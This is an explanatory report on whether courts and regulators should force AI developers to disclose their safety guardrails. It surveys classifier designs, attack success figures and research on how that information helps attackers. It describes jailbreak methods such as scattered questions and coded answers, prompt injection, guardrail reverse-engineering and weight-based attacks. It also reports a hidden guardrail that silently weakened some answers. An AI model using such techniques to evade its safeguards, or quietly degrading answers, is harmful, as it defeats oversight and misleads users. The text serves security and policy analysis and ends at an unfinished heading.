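# Security costs of forcing disclosure of AI safety guardrails

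## What guardrails consist of and who asks to see them

A guardrail is any measure that stops a deployed AI model from giving harmful help. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from huge collections of text, and a model that can explain how a vaccine works can usually also explain a good deal about the virus. Developers therefore add guardrails before they sell access, some inside the model and some around it. Users who still want the harmful help write jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to give it despite the guardrails. A universal jailbreak, which works across many requests, is the most worrying kind because a novice can reuse it at every step of a long project.

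Courts, regulators and auditors increasingly ask developers to show how their guardrails work, because outsiders have little reason to trust a company's claim that its product is safe if they can't check it. But a detail that helps an outsider check a guardrail may also help someone defeat it. The risk depends a lot on what is disclosed, which can range from a sentence in a press release to a full copy of a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour.

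### One request, four layers

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to purify a restricted chemical for a weapon. An input classifier reads the whole prompt first. Safety classifiers like this one are separate models, usually smaller than the ones they protect, that score prompts or answers for harm and block those above a threshold. If the classifier blocks the prompt, the main model does not answer it. Products differ in what they show the user next. On Claude Fable 5, which the US company Anthropic released in June 2026, a weaker model answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

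If the request gets through, it reaches the main model, which refusal training has taught to decline harmful requests. The model's decision is the text it writes, so this layer leaves no separate score to inspect later. It is also weaker than one might expect. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used a sample of prompts from people attacking Anthropic's system to measure the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. The rate was about 16% against a model with no refusal training, which is low, probably because the attackers had reworded their questions so heavily to get past the guardrails. Refusal training reduced it only to 14%. Adding an input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%.

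The output classifier scores the answer after every token (a word or piece of a word) as the model writes it, and cuts the answer off once the score passes the threshold. Its effectiveness also depends on the code around it. In the same trial, one attacker's apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be caused by a bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

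The last layer, account monitoring, works on stored conversations. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its strongest models for 30 days, partly for this purpose, and its safeguards plan includes offline classifiers that look for jailbreak attempts and are more powerful than the live ones. Monitoring can catch an attack spread over many innocent-looking requests. It also produces the most detailed records of any layer, which consist of the conversations and the flags on them.

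These layers now matter a great deal. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model under two names. Fable is open to everyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology guardrails. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Someone who fully defeats Fable's guardrails would have roughly the same access as an organisation approved for Mythos.

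### How a developer builds a classifier

Anthropic's design comes from the paper by Sharma and colleagues. It starts with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for what the classifier should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the rules class purifying restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining high-school chemistry as harmless. A model without refusal training then writes queries that cover the categories, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers translate and paraphrase these examples and add known jailbreaking tricks, so that the training data includes disguised harmful requests. They also have a model invent further attacks, add ordinary harmless text, and fine-tune a language model (train an existing one further) on all of this data. For the output classifier, training compares the score after each token with the label of the finished text, which pushes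 the score up early in a harmful answer.

Developers set the threshold last, and in doing so they choose how many innocent users to turn away. Sharma and colleagues tried combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. On one set of everyday multi-turn conversations, for instance, wrongful refusals could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points. They designed their first prototype for robustness above all else, and it refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's consumer site. A later version, with more rules describing harmless content, more varied training data and new thresholds, added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate.

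Anthropic has since replaced that version too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports two kinds of attack that got past it. An attacker could scatter a harmful question across an innocuous-looking file and ask the model to reassemble it. An attacker could also get the model to answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, so that the answer looked harmless to the output classifier. The version was vulnerable because it checked the question and the answer separately, with a different classifier for each.

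The replacement is an exchange classifier, which reads the answer in the light of the question. It cost 50% more to run than the old pair, so the researchers put a much cheaper check in front of it: a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the main model's activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes anyway while it writes. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic on to the exchange classifier, and for that traffic the system combines the two results:

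final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In a month-long trial on live traffic that began in December 2025, the new system flagged 0.05% of queries. Attackers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the new system adds roughly 1% to the computation required, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI also uses two tiers, the first of which is a fast topic filter.

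Guardrail settings keep changing after launch. Anthropic chose a wide "safety margin" for Fable 5. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that this means blocking many requests that are probably benign, so that a small breach of the classifier unlocks harmless tasks rather than dangerous ones. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85%. A description of the biology guardrail that a court obtained in June could have been badly out of date by the time anyone argued about it.

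### What there is to disclose

Running from general to specific, these are the facts a developer could hand over, with Anthropic's systems as the example.

| Fact | What it consists of |
|---|---|
| That a layer exists | Fable 5 has live classifiers, safety training, access controls and offline monitoring |
| Written policy | Four categories of cybersecurity task, from ransomware (block) to patch management (allow) |
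| Measured error rates | 0.05% of live queries flagged; one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts |
| Architecture | Probe first, exchange classifier second, and the formula that combines their scores |
| Known weaknesses | Scattered questions and coded answers, with illustrations of each |
| Test prompts | The questions and attack texts behind the error rates |
| Thresholds | The score at which the probe escalates, and the score at which the system blocks |
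| Training data | The synthetic queries, the answers and the disguised attacks |
| Weights | The classifier itself, ready to run on someone else's computer |

Anthropic has published material on each of the first five items in the table, sometimes at length. Its July 2026 cybersecurity policy lists dozens of specific activities and specifies which of them the classifiers should stop. For items further down the table, the company mostly publishes descriptions instead of the items themselves, such as how it generated the training data or what false-alarm rate a threshold aims for. Sharma and colleagues say in a footnote that they leave out certain details to keep the system secure, but the same paper prints its constitutions in full, along with the templates that wrap the text a classifier receives.

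The table is ordered by specificity, not necessarily by usefulness to an attacker. An unfixed weakness may well help an attacker more than an entire training set.

Written information about a guardrail is also different from access to the running system. Black-box access means seeing only a system's inputs and outputs, as any customer does, while white-box access includes its weights, code or internal scores. In practice people often have something in between. The attackers in the 2025 trial had black-box access, but Sharma and colleagues had also described the architecture to them and told them which of their submitted answers counted as successes. Even black-box access alone reveals something about how a guardrail classifies prompts, because every fallback notice on Fable 5 shows the user that a prompt triggered the guardrail.

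It can reveal too little to an honest evaluator. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes several independent organisations that could not fully evaluate Fable 5, because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to the weaker model.

### The nuclear classifier

Deciding what to publish is harder when some of the secrets belong to a government. Anthropic built a classifier for nuclear-weapons conversations with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment, attacking them with permission to find their weaknesses. The agency then gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish a conversation about developing a weapon from one about nuclear energy,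 medicine or policy. It prepared the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff use it to build the classifier.

The NNSA could not share everything it knew, and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on synthetic data. Anthropic generated hundreds of test prompts from examples the NNSA supplied, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the agency, which checked them against the expected labels. The two organizations then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

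Anthropic published this process and reported that the classifier detected 94.8% of the weapons queries, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. The company withheld the indicators, the test prompts and the threshold.

Outsiders can learn a little from the three figures. With no false alarms, every error was a missed weapons query. These misses were 5.2% of the weapons queries and 3.8% of all the prompts, so weapons queries must have made up about 73% of the test, a far higher share than in real traffic. The perfect score on false alarms rests on the remaining quarter or so of some hundreds of prompts. If that came to 100 benign prompts, a classifier with a true false-alarm rate of 2% or even 3% could still have produced none by luck. When the classifier ran on real conversations, it wrongly flagged some that were only about news from the Middle East, though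 a further step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, cleared them. Anthropic, to its credit, reported all this itself. But outsiders would mainly want to know whether the 94.8% came from hard cases or easy ones, and they can't tell without the prompts.

The indicators came from the NNSA, so a court that ordered Anthropic to produce the basis of this classifier would be demanding the government's information as well as the company's.

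### Who asks, and what they want

Plaintiffs, regulators and auditors may all press a developer to disclose its guardrails. In a lawsuit, someone who blames a model for an injury wants to know what the guardrails did in particular conversations, what the company knew about their failures, and whether it could have done better. In the US, they can seek this through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant documents and data from the other. A regulator is usually less interested in one conversation than in whether the guardrails are adequate now and whether the company follows its published policy. An auditor wants to attack the system and measure error rates afresh rather than rely on the company's figures, and the results can differ from the company's. Anthropic reported that more than 1,000 hours of a public bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak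 of Fable 5, while the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing.

The routes can overlap. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government put export controls on it and on Mythos 5. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a "fragile truce".

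Resolving the directive involved a good deal of disclosure, although the directive did not demand documents. Anthropic says it went through the evidence with officials and trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It says the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new guardrails and found them extraordinarily strong. It also says that much weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. These claims may be right, but the public has only the company's word for them, which is roughly what advocates of more disclosure complain about.

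Their worry is that secrecy hides bad guardrails. The opposite worry is that disclosure helps attackers, and Anthropic had faced both that same week. Fable 5 launched with a guardrail that weakened the model's answers to requests for help in developing frontier language models, without notifying the user. The company disclosed the guardrail's existence in the system card, the technical document that accompanies a release, and estimated that it would affect 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). After an outcry, Anthropic made the guardrail visible and apologised. It explained that "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust" (reproduced in Willison, 2026), and that robustness takes time. This is a sound argument against disclosure, since attackers can practise on whatever they can see. But Anthropic was also admitting that the hidden guardrail could ship sooner because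 it did not have to withstand probing, and a researcher who got a worse answer because of it had no way of finding out.

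## What attackers gain from knowing how a guardrail works

Any customer can probe a guardrail by sending it prompts. An attacker who also had the developer's documents would presumably do better. How much better depends on the document, and nobody has measured it for most of the facts a court might order a developer to hand over. The evidence consists of one recent review, two companies' accounts of working with government testers, and a handful of experiments, most of which changed several variables at once.

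### Open weights, open data and open pipelines

*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, ETH Zurich, 2026) reviews research on whether publishing the parts of a language model makes it more or less secure. It covers the weights, the training data and the pipeline separately. Guardrails are discussed as part of the pipeline, which is the code and documentation for building, testing and serving the model.

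The strongest finding from Zingg and colleagues is that attackers who hold a model's weights can outperform the best outside attacks and cheaply remove its refusal training. Attacks developed on an open model sometimes work on closed ones, so one developer's release may make another's product easier to attack. There is less evidence about access to training data, and most of it concerns languages. Models refuse less reliably in languages that are rare in their training data, and anyone who can search the data can see which languages those are. Zingg and colleagues think this could save an attacker some effort.

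The paper has only one sentence on access to guardrails, which cites three earlier papers as "some evidence" that such access can increase the success rate of attacks. Its conclusion drops the hedge and states that open data and pipelines, like open weights, "increase the attack success rate". The earlier sentence fits the evidence better, though a lawyer arguing against disclosure would naturally quote the conclusion.

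There is also no track record of outsiders reading about the guardrails of a model whose weights stay secret, which is the situation a court order would create. Zingg and colleagues sorted current models by what their developers publish and found no notable example with closed weights but open data or an open pipeline. Anthropic's partial descriptions of its own classifiers are probably the closest precedent.

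The ETH team expects more transparency to make attacks succeed more often or take fewer resources, even though attacks from outside already succeed often. They accept that the same attacks help developers find flaws, but still think attackers benefit more, partly because models are hard to patch and partly because someone who has downloaded a vulnerable model can keep using it forever. That last reason doesn't apply to a guardrail on a company's own servers, where the company can replace a classifier for everyone at once. Their case against openness is therefore much weaker for guardrail documents than for weights. They end by asking for research to quantify the risk from each component.

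### What helped the government testers

In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each described what they had given the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and what resulted.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists most of the facts a court might ask for. Both institutes received architecture details, documented vulnerabilities, internal reports on the safeguards, and the content policy, including specific prohibited requests and the criteria for judging answers. Testers could also see classifier scores as they worked and had several versions of the models, from unprotected to fully guarded.

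Anthropic says the documents let testers aim at promising areas "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses". It says live scores helped testers find vulnerabilities faster, because they could refine an attack instead of guessing why it had failed. The unprotected models let them develop an attack in stages and check how harmful the answers were. Anthropic doesn't say how many reports it received. It says the testers found a range of vulnerabilities, before and after launch, and that one vulnerability led it to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing only that flaw.

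OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that UK AISI's attacks on OpenAI's biology guardrails, from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. The testers had prototypes of the guardrails, models with certain guardrails removed, and OpenAI's internal policy guidance on biological misuse. They could also read the reasoning that OpenAI's monitor models write out as they check conversations, and OpenAI specifically credits this access with making the search more efficient. In separate work, CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and this helped its team understand the product's architecture. The team later found two security vulnerabilities in the released version, which OpenAI fixed within one business day.

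These accounts are good evidence that inside information helps skilled attackers, but poor evidence of how much. Neither company had an equally skilled team work without the documents, so testers who filed a dozen reports with them might have filed eleven without them, or only four. The UK testers also met OpenAI's staff about once a week, and OpenAI had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. OpenAI says real attackers would have none of these advantages and would have found some of the failures much harder to discover.

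The absence of account bans may have mattered as much as the documents. According to OpenAI, by the end of the collaboration, developing a universal attack set off so many monitoring flags that an ordinary user would probably have lost their account before finishing one. Information about a guardrail reduces the number of attempts an attacker needs, so it helps most when the attacker can make only a few, and somewhat less when the product allows many.

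### The written policy

Knowing only that a guardrail exists helps attackers very little, since most will assume it or find out from their first refusal. Knowing the policy behind it helps more, and a 2026 experiment on this question was designed to vary only the attacker's knowledge.

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy et al., 2026) reports that Uber's guardrail blocked over 85% of attacks when the most capable attacker had the word-for-word list of permitted requests, and at least 90% when attackers knew only the general architecture or the exact model and prompt structure. The list helped attackers most. Once they knew a guardrail was there, learning which model was behind it didn't help them further. The paper gives only these rounded minimums, so readers can't calculate the list's exact effect, but it can't have raised the attackers' success rate by more than 15 percentage points.

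That figure may be too low for a determined human attacker. The attackers were commercial AI models, which have their own refusal training, and they declined to write between 17% and 71% of the first-turn attacks. On the other hand, this kind of guardrail's policy is probably unusually valuable to an attacker. The guardrail protects assistants with one job, such as banking or travel, and can turn away anything outside that job, so its list of permitted requests describes exactly what an acceptable request looks like. A general chatbot's policy mostly describes what to block, which is less useful for getting through.

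Pal and colleagues consider an attacker with the full list a fairly low real-world risk, presumably because outsiders rarely get hold of one, though a court order could give them access. The team withheld its production prompt for security and commercial reasons but published the allowed and blocked lists for the four assistants in its tests. That choice seems slightly odd, because this type of information had helped attackers most. It is likely to do little harm, since the lists belong to a benchmark and not to Uber's live products.

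A frontier developer's "policy" could mean two quite different documents. Attackers would gain nothing if a court obtained the policies Anthropic has already published. The version the company gave to government testers, which includes specific prohibited requests and marking criteria, is much closer to Uber's list.

### The architecture

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The researchers generally assumed that an attacker knows the design, a convention called Kerckhoffs's principle in security research. For one defence, they also ran the attack without that knowledge, which comes close to a controlled comparison. Attackers succeeded 76% of the time with no knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time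 with its paper and code.

The attackers' success rate rose by a quarter, but the change looks larger from the defender's side. The share of attacks that the defence stopped fell from 24% to 5%, so disclosure removed most of the protection it had provided.

I would expect

 this to be near the upper end of what a description of an architecture is worth, because this particular defence relied on hiding a check from the attacker. It also guarded against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that an AI will read, such as an email, and not against jailbreaks. Uber's attackers, facing an ordinary classifier, gained nothing from learning which model it ran on. The two results fit together if architecture matters mainly where the design depends on a secret, but they are only two results.

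A more widely quoted pair of figures comes from *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025). Attackers who could tell which layer had blocked them succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 33% for attackers with no access to the target system. An older attack that took no account of the layers scored 0%. The 38-point gap between the first two figures may not come entirely from knowing which layer blocked an attack, because the second group couldn't access the target system at all.

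The gap between 71% and 33% can't be put down to information alone, because the attacks differed in much more than that. The 71% attack used 507 hours of computing on H100s, a type of data-centre chip, and the 33% attack used 15. The higher figure is also the best of four finished attacks. The attackers who scored 33% lacked access to the target, but they had complete access to a stand-in they had built, including its internal scores. To save time, the researchers also picked the most promising attempts by checking them against the target's individual layers, so the 33% figure relied on a little access to the target. A clean test would run the same attack twice on the same budget and tell the attackers which layer blocked them in only one of the runs.

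McKenzie and colleagues recommend that developers make all refusals look alike, which seems sensible on security grounds. At the time, Claude Opus 4 told API users which component had blocked a request. But hiding this also keeps honest users from reporting faults properly. A researcher whose harmless question gets no answer can't tell whether a classifier misfired or the model itself declined.

### Known weaknesses and test results

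There is little direct evidence of how much a developer's list of unfixed weaknesses would help attackers, though it ought to be the most dangerous document the developer has, apart from the model weights. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), an attacker who knew which of six families of attack worked best succeeded on about 50% of single attempts, while the other five families succeeded on between 0% and 21%.

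The experiment also concerned prompt injection, and it used a very small model and only 24 samples per family, which leaves a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. As a rough estimate, an attacker who picked a family at random would have succeeded about 14% of the time, and knowing the best family made a single attempt three to four times as likely to work. Over ten independent attempts, the uninformed attacker would have about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once, and the informed attacker more than a 99% chance. Most of the advantage disappears once the attacker can keep trying. This matches OpenAI's account and suggests that a leaked list of weaknesses does the most damage to a product with strict account monitoring, because it lets an attacker skip many of the failed attempts that could get them noticed.

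A weakness loses its value to attackers once the developer has fixed it. The weaknesses Anthropic described in its own papers were in a system it had already replaced. An order to disclose all known vulnerabilities would cover both fixed and unfixed ones, although almost all the risk comes from disclosing the unfixed ones.

No study in this group separately measures how much test prompts or error rates help an attacker. Test prompts that got past the guardrail are known weaknesses, and those that failed are useful mainly for knowing what not to try. An attacker could use an overall error rate to estimate roughly how hard the job will be. A breakdown by subject might also be useful, because it would show where the guardrail misses most.

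The harm from withholding test results is easier to document. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences, most of which had previously reported attack success rates near zero. The designers had typically tested them against fixed collections of old attacks, or against automated attacks not adapted to the defence. Outsiders could discover this because the designers had published their methods and, in many cases, the defences themselves. A company that releases only a near-zero figure is asking the public to trust a kind of measurement that has often proved unreliable.

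### Thresholds and scores

Knowing that a classifier's threshold is 0.8 is of almost no use to an attacker who can't see how a prompt scored. The scores help because they show whether a failed attempt came close.

Researchers usually give attackers several kinds of information at once. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) gives its attacker the detection thresholds along with the model's weights and the detector's other internal settings, so it can't show how much the thresholds alone help. Nasr and colleagues come somewhat closer to isolating the effect of confidence scores. Attackers who saw each detector's score and verdict succeeded more than 90% of the time against three commercial or open detectors and 71% of the time against a fourth, but the researchers did not repeat the attack with the scores hidden. Anthropic's statement that live scores sped up its government testers also suggests that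 scores help attackers, but it too lacks a comparison.

A document produced in a lawsuit might state the classifier's threshold, which is fairly harmless, but it would not give anyone live scores. Stored logs are riskier than the threshold and less risky than live scores. A large set of past prompts with their scores would show in detail how the classifier judges borderline cases, and someone could use it to train an imitation. No experiment here tests how well that would work, but the possibility is a reason for courts to treat a request for logs as more sensitive than a request for settings.

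### Training data and weights

The ETH review's point about languages applies to the training data of classifiers as well as chatbots, since gaps in the examples may become gaps in the protection. Zingg and colleagues also cite research on planting bad examples in training data, which indicates that attackers who know how a developer filters its data can get past the filter. Neither finding shows how much an attacker would gain from seeing a safety classifier's own training set.

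The evidence that disclosure helps attackers is strong only for weights, specifically those of the main model. An attacker who has them can run the model without its surrounding classifiers, leaving only refusal training as a defense. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that attackers with the weights of a small Llama model, made by Meta, obtained harmful answers to more than 70% of requests on each of three test sets. The rates were low without an attack, but this comparison does not separate the effect of having the weights from the effect of attacking. One specially hardened version was more resistant, though attackers still typically obtained harmful answers at several times the rate seen without an attack.

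A classifier's weights give an attacker a private copy to practise on, where no one counts the failures. They don't provide the dangerous model itself, and the attacker still has to get past the live system. The 33% result in STACK came from practice on a rough stand-in built from a different model, so practice on the real classifier would probably work better. For this reason, McKenzie and colleagues advise developers not to release their safeguard models or close relatives of them. They also found that their stand-in attack would not have worked against classifiers that read an answer as the model writes it, as Anthropic's do, so the figure may not carry over to the strongest commercial systems.

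### What attackers can work out for themselves

These gains should be compared with what an attacker can learn without disclosure. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) spent less than $85 in usage fees to build imitations of the guardrails on ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3, using only what any user can see. The imitations matched the guardrails' rules at a rate above 0.92.

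That figure is weaker evidence than it appears that a company has little reason to fight to keep its policy out of court. The match was measured on a multiple-choice test about values, covering nine philosophical and ethical dimensions, not on requests for dangerous help. The imitations were also more permissive than the originals. On a set of jailbreak prompts, ChatGPT's answers scored 0.025 for toxicity on one automated grader, while the imitation's scored 0.201. The imitations correctly distinguished malicious prompts from harmless ones between 84% and 90% of the time. Yao and colleagues did not measure whether having an imitation made it easier to jailbreak the original.

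Even so, a cheap, partial copy is much more useful than none, and the human attackers recruited by Nasr and colleagues did not need one. More than 500 people entered their online competition, with limited information about the defences and limited feedback. Collectively, they succeeded in every scenario, while an automated attack succeeded in 69% of a subset of the same scenarios. The human result required only one success per scenario among hundreds of people, but a popular chatbot has far more than 500 users.

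A guardrail becomes less secret with use, as refusals accumulate and people share what they find. How fast this happens depends on how many attempts the developer tolerates and how often the guardrail changes. Yao and colleagues suggest that developers watch for patterns of probing and keep changing their rules, so that an attacker's imitation of the guardrail goes out of date. A description of last year's guardrail may therefore be of little use to an attacker, but it may still be what a plaintiff injured last year needs.

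### Ranking the facts

The table below is ordered by value to attackers. Compared with an ordering by specificity, this puts thresholds closer to the bottom and unfixed weaknesses almost at the top. The value rankings are judgements, and some rest on little evidence, as the last column shows. Live feedback is a form of access, not a document, but it has its own row because testers found it so useful.

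| Fact | Value to an attacker | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Main model's weights | Very high: the attacker can run it without outside guardrails | Strong: many studies in the ETH review |
| Unfixed weaknesses | High until the developer fixes them | Weak to moderate: Anthropic's testers and one very small experiment |
| Classifier's weights | High: unlimited practice out of sight | Moderate: STACK used a stand-in, not the real classifier |
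| Live feedback (scores, monitor reasoning, which layer blocked) | High | Moderate: both developers report a benefit, but no study isolates it |
| Detailed internal policy | Moderate | Moderate: Uber's test varied knowledge alone, with attackers that often refused |
| Classifier's training data | Probably moderate | Weak: inferred from research on other training data |
| Architecture | Low to moderate; higher if the design relies on a secret | Moderate: 76% against 95% on one defence, no gain from the model's identity at Uber |
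| Test prompts | Low, except for those that still work | None that isolates them |
| Thresholds without scores | Low | None that isolates them |
| Measured error rates | Low; somewhat higher if broken down by subject | None |
| That a layer exists | Very low | Weak, but ordinary use usually reveals it |

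## When secrecy protects a defence and when it does not

A fact that helps attackers may still not be worth hiding, because people who would find and report a guardrail's flaws need many of the same facts. Computer security researchers have debated this trade-off for decades, and most have come to distrust secrecy, but their reasons apply only partly to guardrails.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Auguste Kerckhoffs's *La Cryptographie Militaire* (1883) set out six principles for military ciphers. One of them, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Claude Shannon later restated this more briefly in what is called Shannon's maxim: "The enemy knows the system being used."

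Both are advice to designers, who should assume that the enemy has the plans and make sure the system stays secure anyway. Neither requires anyone to publish the plans. Cipher designers follow the advice by putting all the secrecy into the key, a random number that users can quickly replace if someone steals it.

The opposite practice is security through obscurity, which means relying on an attacker's ignorance of how a defence works. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, concede that the intuition behind it is technically correct. If a developer builds the best defence it can and keeps it secret, attackers have to work out how it operates before they can look for holes. They object to relying on secrecy, because a developer that does so can mistake an untested system for a strong one and loses the outsiders who would have corrected the mistake.

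Their evidence is mostly historical. For a time, many organisations believed they could safely publish a dataset once they had removed the names, and people posted supposedly anonymous census data and Netflix viewing histories online. Some experts had doubts from early on, but organisations became more careful only after researchers showed that they could identify people in the data. Outside scrutiny corrected the false confidence, but nobody could reverse the disclosure, and developers have the same worry about disclosing guardrails.

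Hall and colleagues don't ask for every detail of a system to be public. In the competitions that the US standards agency NIST runs to choose new ciphers, entrants must publish their designs in full, but companies then use the winning ciphers in products whose wider design stays secret. They also cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's caveat that open code is safer only if people study it and the developers fix what they find. They do want AI developers to state clearly what a system does *not* protect against. For example, a developer might disclose that it has never tested a guardrail against an attacker with fifty accounts. That would be useful to customers and regulators, but also to attackers who have that many accounts.

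### Whether a classifier has a key

Kerckhoffs's principle suits ciphers because only one small, replaceable part of a cipher, the key, has to stay secret. A safety classifier has no obvious equivalent.

The threshold is small and replaceable, but attackers gain little from knowing it, so hiding it achieves little. Training data is even less suitable to keep secret. Hall and colleagues point out that security engineers can usually separate a system's design from the private data it handles, but an AI model's training data largely determines what the model does. A developer that published a classifier's design but withheld the data would therefore still be keeping much of the design secret.

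A developer can still keep the weights secret while describing its classifier's architecture, training method and error rates, which is roughly what Anthropic does. But weights make poor keys. An attacker can practise on a nearly right copy of a classifier, whereas a nearly right key normally decrypts nothing. Every refusal also reveals a little about how the classifier classifies prompts, while a good cipher doesn't reveal its key however many messages people send with it. Replacing a key takes seconds, but retraining a classifier takes work, and if the developer uses much the same examples, the new version will probably share many of the old one's weaknesses.

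One dissenting paper, *Gaming Security by Obscurity*, proposes making obscurity more rigorous through "one way programming". This would make a program's logic hard to recover, much as modern ciphers depend on calculations that are hard to reverse. If it worked for classifiers, it would give them something close to a key, but the paper presents it as a hope rather than an existing tool.

The login credentials of an organisation approved to use Mythos are a real key elsewhere in Anthropic's system. An outsider who knew everything about the approval process would still need those credentials to use the model. Fable has no equivalent, because anyone may open an account.

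Hall and colleagues identify another difference, for which they know of no good analogue in security research. A classifier's score is a proxy for harm, and by Goodhart's law a proxy stops being a good measure when people start aiming at it. Publishing a full description can therefore make a classifier less effective even if the description reveals no bug. But reviewers will understand the system poorly if their description leaves out the measures, and Hall and colleagues don't resolve this problem.

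A guardrail can't fully satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle, but a developer can still use the principle as a test. It can give a red team every document about the guardrail and compare the team's attack success rate with that of attackers who have seen none of them. A large gap means the guardrail depends on secrecy, which the developer would want to know even if no court ever asks for the documents.

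### Anderson's equivalence argument

In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson defends a theorem that opening a system helps attackers and defenders equally, under the standard assumptions about how software improves with testing. The theorem had alarmed some readers, who took it as a general claim that open systems are no better than closed ones.

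Suppose a program has many bugs, and the chance that bug *i* is still undetected after *t* random tests is e^(−E_i t), where E_i is how readily that bug shows itself. Testers find the obvious bugs first, so the ones that remain are harder and harder to find. When Anderson adds up the remaining bugs, the chance that the next test causes a failure comes out at about

E ≈ K / t

where K depends on how good the code was to begin with. In plain terms, a program that should run for 10,000 hours without failing needs something like 10,000 hours of testing.

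Suppose the company hides the source code from its own testers as well as from attackers, which makes every bug λ times harder for both to find, and let λ be 5. The testers' 10,000 hours then achieve only what 2,000 hours would have achieved before, so they leave behind a program with five times the failure rate. Attackers search it at a fifth of their former speed, which is the usual argument for secrecy. But the two factors of λ cancel, so attackers need as long to find a bug as they did when the code was public.

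The two effects cancel only if secrecy slows testers as much as attackers. A guardrail developer's own staff can see everything, so secrecy mainly slows attackers. Anderson answers that tens of thousands of outside testers soon outweigh a few dozen insiders, even if λ is as high as 100. That was plausible for commercial software with a large trial release, but it is less plausible for guardrails. Outside attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on Anthropic's 2026 classifier system, about one person's full-time work for a year, and a company could easily match that with its own staff. Ordinary users put in vastly more hours, but few of them are trying to break anything, and those who succeed may not report it. In Anderson's terms, secrecy probably gives a guardrail developer some advantage, provided the insiders do the testing, though Anderson warns that evaluators on a vendor's payroll are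 often much worse at finding flaws than hostile outsiders.

The argument also assumes that a system has many independent bugs, that testers find them at random, and that the developer fixes each one immediately. Real vendors are slower. A study Anderson cites found that IBM fixed mainframe bugs the eighth time someone reported them. A chatbot company doesn't have to wait for customers to install a patch, but it has to retrain the classifier without making it block many harmless requests, so it may not be able to fix a bug immediately.

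The most important question for guardrails is whether attackers and defenders find flaws independently of each other. Anderson gives the extreme case of a system with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find. An attacker who can use any of them will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, and is very unlikely to have fixed the one the attacker finds. Jailbreaks may be like this, since there are endless ways to reword a request. If they are, outside reviewers could report flaws for years and hardly reduce the risk.

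If many jailbreaks share a cause, one repair can stop all of them. Anthropic's exchange classifier, for instance, addressed both the scattered questions and the coded answers that had got past its older system. Nobody seems to have measured how many guardrail flaws share a cause, though the case for giving reviewers access to guardrails depends heavily on that number.

Shared flaws can also make a secret system fail suddenly. Banks protected cash-machine PINs for years with special processors whose design few people outside the payment industry had studied. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Secrecy had arguably protected the banks until then, but their customers had no way of knowing how weak the processors were.

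### Pits, cameras and chatbots

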